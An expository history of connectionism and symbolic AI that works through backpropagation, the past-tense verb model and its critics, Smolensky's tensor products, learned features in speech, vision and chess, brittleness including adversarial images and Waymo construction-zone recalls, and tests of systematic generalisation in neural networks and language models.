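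For each unit, the method calculates a number δ, which says how fast the error would grow if the unit's total input rose slightly. For an output unit with a sigmoid curve, output o and correct answer t, the squared error gives:

δ = 2(o − t) × o(1 − o)

The factor o(1 − o) is the slope of the sigmoid. A hidden unit with output h affects the error only through the units it feeds. Its δ is therefore the sum of their δs, each multiplied by the weight v of the connection, times the slope of its own curve:

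δ(hidden) = h(1 − h) × Σ v δ(next layer)

The rate of change for any weight is then the δ of the unit it leads to, multiplied by the signal it carries.

Suppose an output unit gives 0.8 when it should give 0. Its δ is 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.256. A hidden unit with an output of 0.6 feeds the output unit through a weight of 2, so the hidden unit's δ is 0.6 × 0.4 × 2 × 0.256, or about 0.12. This is positive, so gradient descent lowers the weights on the hidden unit's active inputs. If the connecting weight were −2, the δ would be about −0.12 and those weights would rise, because a more active hidden unit would push the output down. The same calculation can continue backwards through any number of layers. It would not work with Rosenblatt's units, because a step function has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump.

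Minsky and Papert had wondered whether someone would discover a powerful convergence theorem for multilayer networks. Backpropagation had no such theorem. It can get stuck at weights that no small change improves, but in practice it often found good weights, including for exclusive-or.

Rumelhart, James McClelland and the PDP Research Group presented the revived approach in the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). "Distributed" meant that a concept was a pattern of activity over many units, and that each unit took part in many concepts. Suppose four units represent "dog" as 1, 1, 0, 1 and "wolf" as 1, 1, 0, 0. Training the network to answer that dogs have fur strengthens the weights from the first, second and fourth units. The first two are also active for "wolf", so the network becomes more likely to answer that wolves have fur, although no example mentioned wolves. If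 each animal had a separate unit, learning about dogs would not change the network's answers about wolves. The drawback of shared units is that the network also becomes more likely to attribute fur to anything with a similar pattern, even if it has none.

### Past tenses without rules

Children learning English often say "came" and "went" correctly at first, later say "comed" and "goed", and finally return to the correct forms. They still add -ed to new verbs, so a child taught an invented verb such as "rick" will say "ricked". This looks like good evidence that they have learned a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, tried to produce the same behaviour in a network that contained no rule. They compared the behaviour to the regular shape of a honeycomb, which forms as balls of wax press against one another, without the pattern being stated anywhere.

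Rumelhart and McClelland's network took the sound of a verb's basic form as input and produced the sound of its past tense. They broke each word into overlapping groups of three sounds, so "came", with the sounds K, A and M, became #KA, KAM and AM#, where # marks the edge of the word. With 35 sounds there would be 42,875 such groups even without the edges, which was too many for their computers. They therefore described the sounds by features, such as whether the air flow stops or where in the mouth the sound is made, and chose 460 combinations of these features. Each combination had one input unit and one output unit, so the network had 460 × 460 = 211,600 connections and no hidden units. Although it became one of the best-known networks of the backpropagation era, it learned by Rosenblatt's rule, and its outputs were partly random.

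The 506 verbs came in three groups:

| Group | Regular | Irregular | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 most frequent | 2 | 8 | 10 rounds of training alone |
| 410 of medium frequency | 334 | 76 | 190 further rounds, together with the first ten |
| 86 of low frequency | 72 | 14 | testing only |

After ten rounds, the network did about equally well on the regular and irregular verbs in the first group. When 410 new verbs were added, its performance on the eight irregular verbs from the first group dropped. For about twenty rounds it favoured forms such as "comed" or "camed" over "came". It then began to favour the correct forms, and by the end it made almost no errors on the 420 training verbs.

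Rumelhart and McClelland explain the dip with a network of eight input units and eight output units. Each input pattern contains one number from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to copy the first two numbers and swap 7 with 8, so 2 5 8 becomes 2 5 7. One exception, 1 4 7, stays as it is. When the network trains on just these two patterns, it learns both about equally well, because nothing in the training shows which one is regular. When it trains on all 18 possible patterns, 17 of them push the weights towards swapping, and after ten rounds it wrongly turns 1 4 7 into 1 4 8. Once it makes few mistakes on the regular patterns, most of the remaining corrections come from the exception, and it slowly learns that too.

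This does explain how one mechanism can produce both the rule and the exceptions. But the timing of the dip depends on the training schedule. Rumelhart and McClelland changed the list of verbs, which raised the share of regular ones from 20% to 80% all at once. They conceded that this exaggerated a child's experience, but pointed out in defense that children's vocabularies do grow explosively at some point.

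In *On Language and Connectionism*, Pinker and Prince praised the model for making precise predictions but found that it could not represent certain words, could learn rules that no human language has, could not explain why regular and irregular verbs differ, and did not master the past tense. They also rejected its explanation of errors such as "comed".

Some of these problems follow from the way the network represents words. Since it treats a word as an unordered set of sound groups, different words with repeated sounds can have identical representations. If each letter stood for one sound, "banana" and the invented word "bananana" would both consist of #BA, BAN, ANA, NAN and NA#. The network could also learn to form the past tense by reversing the sounds of every verb, which only requires connecting the unit for each group to the unit for its mirror image. And because its only input is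 sound, it has to give "ring" the same past tense in "she rang the bell" and "soldiers ringed the city".

These are serious objections to this network, but a different code or extra inputs might remove them. Pinker and Prince accepted this in a reply to Stevan Harnad, saying that they had never claimed such networks could not learn the past tense in principle and that they were concerned with what children actually do. Prince and Pinker (1988) added that researchers could either test the specific predictions of simple networks or fall back on networks so general that they could implement any rule, in which case the rule would still be the explanation.

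Later research on children and adults gave the network side some support. McClelland and Patterson note that the rule theory predicts that children learn the regular past tense suddenly and that a verb's sound and meaning don't affect it. They report evidence that learning is gradual and that both sound and meaning have an effect. These effects are better evidence than gradual learning, because a child who applied a rule only some of the time would also seem to learn gradually. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear which side had won, but found that the model's core ideas had spread into many areas of language research.

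Rumelhart and McClelland's model of the past tense still relied partly on hand-design. They didn't write a rule for forming the past tense, but they chose the model's 460 combinations of features, partly so that the network would generalise in the right way.

### Dogs chase cats

Pinker and Prince distinguished between two things a successful network might show. It might replace symbols altogether, leaving rules as nothing more than rough summaries of what the units do. Or it might show how the brain carries out symbol manipulation, much as a circuit diagram shows how a computer runs a program. They also allowed for intermediate cases, in which networks would lead psychologists to new kinds of symbols. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that only the circuit-diagram role was open to connectionism. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

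1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs.
2. Symbol systems explain this. Both thoughts are structures made of the same parts, and whatever can build one can build the other.
3. If a network's representations have no such structure, it does not explain systematicity. One could give it a unit for "dogs chase cats" and none for "cats chase dogs".
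4. If its representations do have such structure, and its processes respond to that structure, the network implements a symbol system.
5. Therefore connectionism either fails to explain thought or describes the machinery on which a symbol system runs.

Both sides agreed that the mind represents the world and disagreed only about whether its representations have parts that can recombine. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is consistent with brains being networks. McCulloch and Pitts had shown that a network of neurons can run a symbol system, and Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to accept connectionism as a theory of how this happens.

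The second premise is weaker than it looks. A symbol system does not have to be systematic, because a programmer can write a grammar that allows "dogs" only before the verb and "cats" only after it, so that the system builds "dogs chase cats" but never "cats chase dogs". Symbols make systematicity easy to arrange, but something else, such as learning or evolution, has to explain why people's minds are systematic. A connectionist could appeal to the same causes. Even so, Fodor and Pylyshyn had identified an ability that networks of the time seldom showed without special help.

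### Smolensky's tensor products

Paul Smolensky, who had worked with Rumelhart and McClelland, attacked the fourth premise. He proposed a way for a network to represent structure without containing separate symbols for the parts. He represented each word, and each role a word can play, as a list of numbers. To put a word in a role, one multiplies every number in the word's list by every number in the role's list, which gives a tensor product. The sum of these products represents the whole sentence.

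Let dogs be (1, 2) and cats be (3, 1). Let the role of chaser be (1, 1) and the role of chased be (1, −1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so the example leaves it out. (It would need a role of its own, with a third number.) The products are:

dogs as chaser = (1×1, 1×1, 2×1, 2×1) = (1, 1, 2, 2)

cats as chased = (3×1, 3×−1, 1×1, 1×−1) = (3, −3, 1, −1)

Adding them gives the activity of four units for "dogs chase cats":

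(4, −2, 3, 1)

For "cats chase dogs", cats as chaser is (3, 3, 1, 1) and dogs as chased is (1, −1, 2, −2), which add up to:

(4, 2, 3, −1)

Adding the words without roles would give (4, 3) for both sentences, so only the roles distinguish them. The network can also use the roles to recover the words. To find the chaser in the first sentence, it multiplies each number in the first pair by the matching number in the chaser role (1, 1), adds the products, and divides by 2, the sum of the squares of the role's numbers. The first pair gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the chaser is (1, 2), or dogs. The same steps with the chased role, (1, −1), give (3, 1), or cats. All of this uses only multiplication and addition. The recovery is exact here because the two roles are at right angles, meaning that 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0.

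None of the four units stands for dogs or for cats. The first has an activity of 4 in both sentences, 1 from dogs and 3 from cats. Smolensky therefore held that the parts of a thought are real features of the overall pattern, but that the activities of the units cause what happens next. On his view, symbolic descriptions are approximately true, just as older physics is approximately true of objects that quantum mechanics describes exactly.

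Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that a part which never appears on its own cannot cause anything, whereas in a symbol system the symbol for dogs is physically present whenever the whole structure is. They also pointed out that a network with tensor products need not be systematic. The first objection seems too strict, because a linear network can respond to the chaser alone, by the calculation above, and its response changes if and only if the chaser's pattern does. The second is correct but also applies to symbol systems.

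A practical drawback of the method is that each further level of embedding doubles the size of the pattern. To represent "birds know that dogs chase cats", for example, one could treat the four-number pattern for "dogs chase cats" as a word and multiply it by a role, which takes eight numbers.

The patterns in Smolensky's construction meet Touretzky's standard for symbols because their parts combine systematically, even though no unit corresponds to a word. If Touretzky is right, a network that used these patterns would support the claim in the Simon hypothesis that thought needs symbol structures, while showing that those structures need not look like lists in LISP. Smolensky showed that a network could hold such structures, but he chose the roles and the method of combining them himself, so he did not show that training would produce them.

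### Computing below the level of concepts

The word "symbol" caused much of the trouble in this exchange. Chalmers suggested comparing the objects a system computes on with the objects it uses to represent things. In a LISP program, both are symbols such as ELEPHANT, whereas a connectionist system computes on units and weights but represents things with whole patterns. Chalmers took this distinction from Smolensky, who had proposed that no complete and precise account of intuitive thinking exists at the level of concepts.

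This distinction doesn't depend on hardware. As Chalmers points out, researchers usually ran their networks as programs on ordinary computers. A network with one unit for dogs and another for cats would count as symbolic, because each unit it computes on also represents something.

The past-tense network is harder to classify. None of its units stood for a word, but each stood for a combination of sound features, so the units did represent something. Fodor and Pylyshyn made a similar point about Smolensky's theory, in which the small parts also have meanings, though finer ones than those of words. A system can therefore compute below the level of representation for some things and not for others, as the past-tense network did for words but not for sounds.

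In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) wanted the two camps to stop competing and called the question of which approach was best "simply a wrong question". Symbolic programs were good at pursuing goals and searching systematically, but they could not cope with exceptions or loose analogies. That was why robots could assemble machinery in factories but not help with housework. Networks were good at recognising patterns and retrieving knowledge, but poor at parsing and at reasoning in several steps. He thought they lacked the short-term memory to hold one part of a problem while working on another.

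Minsky wanted systems with several kinds of representation, and managers that would switch between them when one got stuck. Two armchairs of the same shape are equally good for sitting in but may be very different to carry upstairs, so no single measure of similarity suits every purpose. He blamed the lack of such systems on a wish to explain the mind with a few simple laws, as in physics, when the mind was more like a product of biology. Gupta and colleagues' 1993 check reader combined the approaches in this spirit, using a hand-coded rule to settle a neural network's confusions between 3 and 8. Minsky's advice was sensible, but he did not say how the managers would choose a method, which is the problem of relevance again.

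He also did not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who were asking what human thought consists of, not what engineers should build. To test their claim on a network, researchers would have to train it on many sentences without giving it roles or grammar, then check whether it handled familiar words in arrangements that were absent from its training. A success would show that systematic behaviour does not require people to design the structure. Researchers could then examine the units to see whether the network had formed its own symbol structures. The past-tense network learned from 420 verbs, one at a time, and never processed a sentence. Researchers have since run such tests on far larger networks trained on ordinary text.

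## Learned features replace hand-designed ones, 1990 to 2020

Rumelhart and McClelland's hand-picked sound features were typical of their time. In 1990 most programs for speech, photographs or chess depended on features people had designed, even if the programs learned how much weight to give each one. By 2020 the leading programs learned the features too.

### Speech

The change began first in speech recognition. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton recalls a 1970s competition sponsored by the US Defense Department's research agency. Many entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract, he writes, but they lost to entrants using hidden Markov models, which were more statistical and needed much more computation.

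A hidden Markov model treats a word as a chain of short sounds. The program cuts a recording into slices of, say, ten milliseconds. At each slice the model either stays in the same sound or moves on to the next, with probabilities that training estimates from recordings. If the probability of staying is 0.8, the sound lasts 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 slices on average, or 50 milliseconds. Longer and shorter versions are possible too, so nobody has to write separate rules for slow and fast speakers. Each sound also has its own probabilities for what a slice of it will look like. The program then searches for the words W that make this product largest:

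P(recording | W) × P(W)

The second factor is the probability of the words before anyone has heard the recording. Suppose the sound after "she wants" fits "I scream" slightly better than "ice cream" (0.005 against 0.004). If "ice cream" has a probability of 0.01 in that position and "I scream" only 0.00001, the product of the two factors is 800 times larger for "ice cream".

Neural networks later took over scoring the sounds. *Deep Learning for AI* dates the breakthrough to 2009, when two graduate students using graphics chips slightly beat the best earlier results on TIMIT, a standard set of recordings. In 2010 essentially the same network beat the best large-vocabulary systems without first adjusting to each speaker. By 2012 Google was using a version in Android's voice search. These early networks replaced only part of the older systems, since a hidden Markov model still assembled the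 sounds into words.

### Edges and photographs

For photographs, one of the most successful hand-designed features was a histogram of edge directions. To compute it, a program compares the brightness of each pixel's neighbours. Suppose the left neighbour has a brightness of 50 and the right 90, while the one above has 60 and the one below 90. Brightness rises by 40 from left to right and by 30 from top to bottom, so the change has a strength of √(40² + 30²) = 50 and points about 37 degrees below the horizontal. The program sorts directions into eight ranges of 45 degrees each, and adds 50 to the total for the range from 0 to 45. Repeating this for every pixel in a small square gives eight totals. SIFT, a widely used feature of this kind, describes a patch of an image with 16 such squares, or 128 numbers.

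If every pixel becomes brighter by the same amount, the totals stay the same, because they depend only on differences between pixels. Doubling the contrast doubles all the totals, so the program divides them by their overall size to cancel the effect. An edge that moves by one pixel usually stays in the same square, so the histogram hardly changes, whereas moving a thin handwritten 1 by one column changes 24 pixels.

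A trained classifier then learned which histograms went with which objects. These systems were therefore not symbolic in Newell and Simon's sense, but people had still decided in advance that edges mattered and how to summarise them.

A convolutional network learns this step as well. Each unit in its first layer receives input from a small patch, and the network applies the same weights at every position in the image. With weights of −1, 0 and 1 for three neighbouring pixels, a unit computes the left-to-right difference in the example, 90 − 50 = 40. Training sets these weights and usually produces edge detectors in the first layer, so the designers of SIFT were right to use edges. But a network can have many more layers, each combining the features of the one before, and people had found it much harder to design the features that should come after edges.

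The decisive comparison was the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and had five guesses per image. Alex Krizhevsky's convolutional network, AlexNet, was wrong 15% of the time, according to IEEE Spectrum. The second-best entry, which relied on hand-designed features, was wrong 26% of the time. Both systems had learned from the same labelled photographs, so the gap is good evidence for learned features and not just for learning in general. But AlexNet also had 650,000 units and ran on graphics chips, and a small network would not have won. Almost all entrants used neural networks the following year, and by 2017 many had error rates of about 5%.

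### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, scored a chess position by adding up the values of about 8,000 features (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*). Some were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square, while others were elaborate. A rook is useful on a file (a column of the board) that has no pawns in its way, so one table gave values to rooks according to which pawns stood on the file, whether enemy pieces guarded its far end and how close it was to the centre. The team designed and tuned the large majority of features and weights by hand. In one of the few exceptions, the team used an automatic tool to check its hand-set weights for pawns that shelter the king, and found them systematically too low.

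Deep Blue combined these features with an enormous search. It averaged 126 million positions per second in its longer searches, or about 23 billion in three minutes. That was enough to look about twelve moves ahead on every line, counting each player's moves separately, and further on some. With thirty legal moves per position, twelve moves lead to more than 10^17 positions, but a method called alpha-beta search can skip most of them. Suppose White has already found a move that secures a score of 3 and is considering an alternative. If Black has a reply that holds White to 1, the search can reject that alternative without examining Black's other replies. In the best case, this leaves about 1.5 billion positions to examine.

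In 1976, Newell and Simon doubted that brute-force search would yield good chess. They knew about alpha-beta search but underestimated the effect of faster hardware. They were right that knowledge mattered. After losing to Kasparov in 1996, the Deep Blue team considered the search good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. Campbell and colleagues count both search and evaluation among the critical reasons for Deep Blue's victory in the rematch.

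DeepMind's program AlphaZero had no such list of features. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules of the game. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program uses these numbers to search a tree of continuations. It favours moves that have a high probability, have led to good positions so far, and have not yet been tried often.

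AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. After each game, gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce this error:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the actual result, and π is the share of the search that went to each move. A further term keeps the weights small. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the search, after looking ahead, spends 12.5%, 75% and 12.5% of its effort on them. The error term containing π and p is then 1.19, and it would fall to 0.74 if the network's probabilities matched the search's shares. The network learns to guess immediately what previously took a search to find, and the improved network makes the next search better.

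Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, after four hours of training on more than 5,000 specialised chips. In a match of 100 games it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Playing with one minute for every move and a rather small memory may have handicapped Stockfish. But the same method also beat a champion program at shogi (Japanese chess) and an earlier DeepMind program at Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that no scientist had been able to find successful heuristics for Go. In 2020 Stockfish adopted a neural network for evaluating positions.

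AlphaZero is strong evidence against designing features by hand, but it fits Newell and Simon's account of problem solving fairly well. It still generates and searches symbol structures, in this case chess positions. Its network provides the selectivity they had admired in grandmasters, without anyone having to write down 50,000 patterns.

### Why learning won

Sutton thinks researchers tend to work as if their computing power were constant. If it were, adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a program. But the cost of computation has fallen exponentially. If it halves every two years, the same money buys 32 times as much computation after ten years and about 1,000 times as much after twenty. Search and learning can use all the extra power, whereas a chess rule about rooks is no more accurate on a faster machine. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge always helps in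 the short term, but progress then levels off and a more general method eventually overtakes it. Building in knowledge need not conflict with using more computation, but it takes time away from work on search and learning, and it tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale up.

Sutton's history is slightly oversimplified. He presents Deep Blue as a defeat for researchers who relied on human knowledge, but leaves out the machine's 8,000 features. Falling prices also explain only part of the growth in computing power. An OpenAI analysis cited by IEEE Spectrum found that the computing power behind the largest systems doubled every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months after that. The later rate is more than tenfold a year, much faster than prices fell, so companies must also have been spending a great deal more. They kept spending because larger networks kept getting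 better, which supports Sutton's main point.

Computing power would matter less if a few hundred rules covered nearly everything. Natural data don't seem to be like that. A few patterns are very common, many more are fairly common, and behind them comes an apparently endless tail of ever rarer ones. A power law gives a simple model of this. Suppose the n most common rules leave the following share of cases uncovered:

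1/√(n + 1)

The first rule then covers 29% of cases, the second adds 13% and the third 8%. At the pace of XCON's developers, about fifty rules per person-year, the labour would be:

| Cases covered | Rules needed | Labour | How often the last rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99 | 2 person-years | 1 case in 2,000 |
| 99% | 9,999 | 200 person-years | 1 case in 2 million |
| 99.9% | 999,999 | 20,000 person-years | 1 case in 2 billion |

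Each tenfold cut in failures takes a hundred times as many rules. The exponent is invented, but under any power law, eliminating the last few per cent of failures takes far more rules than eliminating the rest. This would explain why the developers of Cyc and of wide-coverage grammars could keep adding rules for years without finishing.

Neural networks have to learn the same long tail of rare patterns. If a network needed ten examples to learn a pattern, it would need about 20,000 cases to learn the 99 most common patterns and 20 billion to learn the million most common. But where the data exist, a computer can process 20 billion examples much more cheaply than people can write a million rules. In the 1980s computing was so expensive that writing rules was often cheaper, which made it a reasonable choice for MYCIN or XCON.

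A network may also need fewer examples than this, because what it learns about one thing, such as dogs, carries over to similar things, such as wolves. *Deep Learning for AI*, by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, contrasts symbols, which have no meaningful internal structure, with vectors of neural activity, which can be more or less alike. In the paper's example, Tuesday and Thursday have very similar vectors. A network that has learned that roads are busy on Tuesday mornings will predict the same for Thursdays. In a LISP program, TUESDAY has no more in common with THURSDAY than with ELEPHANT until someone links them, for instance by recording that both are weekdays.

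### Brittleness in trained networks

*Deep Learning for AI* concedes that systems trained on labels or rewards are still often brittle outside the narrow domain of their training. They can also be worse than expert systems at noticing unfamiliar input. MYCIN rejected names of bacteria that it did not contain, but a digit network with ten output units produces ten numbers for any image. Given a capital B, its unit for 8 may well produce a high output.

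In 2013 researchers found that they could make a network misclassify a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. This works partly because many small changes can add up to a large one. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 brightness values. Suppose each value runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, and a sigmoid unit gives each one a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker raises every value with a positive weight by one step and lowers the others by one step. The unit's total rises by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9, which is enough to move its output from about 0.05 to about 0.95. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically shift the total by only 0.015. Real networks have many layers, but their response to small changes is often close enough to a weighted sum for the attack to work.

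Training on altered images makes a network much harder to fool, but it usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary images and protects best against the kinds of change included in the training. Such precisely coordinated changes hardly ever occur by accident, so these images are mainly a security problem. They also show that a network can label nearly every photograph as people do while relying on quite different features.

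Driverless cars are a better test of brittleness in ordinary use. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had logged more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's finding that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, does not rely on Waymo's comparison and gives a similar reduction of 81% in injury crashes over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The robots of Thorpe and colleagues, by contrast, failed badly as soon as they left the building.

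But the cars had trouble with roadworks. Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists six times in April 2026 when cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. By the end of June it had updated the software on all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver.

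On 5 November three cars entered another construction closure, on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes the state's complaint of "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite the earlier corrections. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that by the end of the month Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

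The long tail helps explain how both records can be true. An average over millions of miles depends mostly on common situations, which the cars handle very well. Closures are rare, and the cones and signs differ each time. A car can therefore be much safer than a human driver overall and still drive into a place that most people would know to avoid.

The safety figures are also of little use for judging freeway driving, because the IIHS data end in 2024 and Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways only in November 2025. Bryan Reimer, who studied automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software change constantly, so data from older miles may not reflect the present system.

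We also cannot attribute all of this to learning, because Waymo's filing does not identify the faulty part of the software. Overlooking a construction zone sounds like a failure of perception, but ranking hazards wrongly could just as well come from code that a person wrote.

### What people still design

One can object that hand-design never went away. People invented the rule for changing a network's weights, chose the number of layers in AlexNet and decided that it should use convolution. Sutton grants that vision networks still have convolution and certain kinds of invariance built in. Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators collected more than a million photographs for ImageNet, labelled with categories that people had drawn up. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a way of encoding the board and the goal of winning.

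What people design has nonetheless become much more general. Deep Blue's table for rooks is useless in Go. Silver and colleagues used the same network architecture and almost the same settings for three games, though they trained a separate copy for each. Convolution builds in the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting elsewhere, but the network learns the patterns themselves in training.

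Networks have also come to need fewer labels. A label that assigns a photograph to one of 1,000 categories carries at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information, while the photograph contains far more. *Deep Learning for AI* therefore describes self-supervised learning, where a network learns by predicting a hidden part of its input from the rest, as a promising approach. Language models learn from text this way, so nobody has to label the sentences.

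Goals are harder to learn from data than features are. Waymo's June update changed the priority its cars gave to construction zones over other freeway hazards, and its engineers could not have worked out the right priority from more driving data without first deciding which behaviour counted as good.

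## Symbol-like structure inside trained networks, 2018 to 2026

Nils Nilsson defended the Simon hypothesis against the charge that its symbols lacked grounding. In 2007 he also wrote that if supposedly non-symbolic systems ever proved theorems, made plans and summarised news stories, he expected the best explanation to be that they used symbols after all. Language models now do all three, although nobody wrote symbols for them. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) call these models purely connectionist because they represent information as vectors and their training does not explicitly reward symbol manipulation.

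Success at these tasks doesn't prove Nilsson right, because counting anything that proves theorems as a user of symbols would be circular. Better evidence comes from testing whether a network can combine familiar parts in new ways and examining what its units do when it succeeds.

### Learning to "jump twice"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, gave neural networks the kind of test needed to assess Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. They wrote a small grammar that generates 20,910 commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turning left twice, jumping once and walking three steps. The networks read each command one word at a time and then output the actions.

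When Lake and Baroni trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Training on only 4% of the commands, about 840, still gave about 93% accuracy. The networks could handle commands they had never seen, but a random split doesn't test them on much that is new, because nearly every part of a test command also appears in similar training commands.

In a harder test, the training data contained "jump" only as a command on its own, but it contained other verbs in longer commands, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left". Anyone who knows what "jump" and "run twice" mean can work out "jump twice". The best network got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. In another test, the networks trained on commands that needed at most 22 actions and were tested on commands that needed 24 to 48. The best score was 20.8%.

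The networks' internal patterns help explain the first failure. The pattern for "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to "look" and 0.65 to "walk", where 1 means that two patterns point in the same direction. The closest pattern to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had not learned that jumping was the same kind of action as running, so its training on "run twice" did not carry over to "jump". Networks did much better on "turn left" under the same conditions, with 90.3% accuracy, because the action of turning left also occurs in commands such as "walk left". Even then, one network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

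A system that had learned "do X twice" as a rule would not have needed any composed "jump" commands in its training data. The network improved gradually as more were added, getting 38.3% of the others right with eight and 88.4% with 32.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that the test does not necessarily measure strong generalisation. The "jump" test was also somewhat unfair, because nothing in the training data shows that "jump" belongs to the same class of words as "run". Lake and Baroni admitted that the setup might be too opaque for a network that knew no other English. The results on longer commands are harder to excuse, because the training data contained every word and every way of combining words that the test required.

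Six years later the same researchers trained a network that passed the "jump" test. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 100,000 tasks. Each task had its own invented language, with about 14 worked examples and some new instructions to carry out. The network never saw the rules of a language and had to infer them from the examples. Words changed meaning from task to task, so the network could not succeed by remembering what a word had meant before.

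Lake and Baroni then compared the network with 25 people on a new language. In one version, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. The word "blicket" makes an alternating pattern, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. The word "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green. People answered correctly 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. On answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%.

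The close match is partly by design, because Lake and Baroni included typical human mistakes in the training data at about the rate people made them. When the best version of the network always gave its most likely answer, it made no mistakes. On the original "jump" test, a similar network failed on 0.22% of commands, while the same type of network with ordinary training failed on 99.27%.

Even with the new training, the network failed on all the longer commands in the original test and on every sentence with an unfamiliar structure in another test. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works when a new task resembles the tasks the network has practised. Still, they had put no symbols or rules into the network, so its success is good evidence that systematic behaviour doesn't require people to build them in. People did, however, design the practice tasks and generate them from explicit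 grammars.

### Small kiwis and long puzzles

Language models learn from far more varied text, and by 2024 they were solving school arithmetic problems very well. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) suspected that the models were matching the problems to similar ones in their training data. They turned 100 problems from a popular test into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They also made versions with extra steps and versions with an irrelevant remark. In one problem with such a remark, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

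| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-27b | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning. The drop in scores when names and numbers were changed is weak evidence for this. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its scores on different sets of 100 problems will typically vary by √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points by chance. Phi-3-mini's scores varied by only about 3 points. Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued in 2025 that several of the reported effects were not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from the critics' assumptions but reject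 those assumptions, arguing that someone who really understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever the numbers. That is a high standard, since people who understand arithmetic still make mistakes.

Accuracy fell by far more than chance would explain when irrelevant remarks were added. Showing the models eight worked solutions to other versions of the same problem, all without the remark, mostly did not help. This is a small example of the relevance problem. A schoolchild might also assume that a teacher who mentions five small kiwis wants them subtracted, and testing people on the same problems would have shown how much of the error came from this assumption. But the assumption poorly explains o1-preview's answer to another problem, which gave today's prices, mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year, and asked what a customer should pay now. The model took off 10% and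 answered $261.90 instead of $291.

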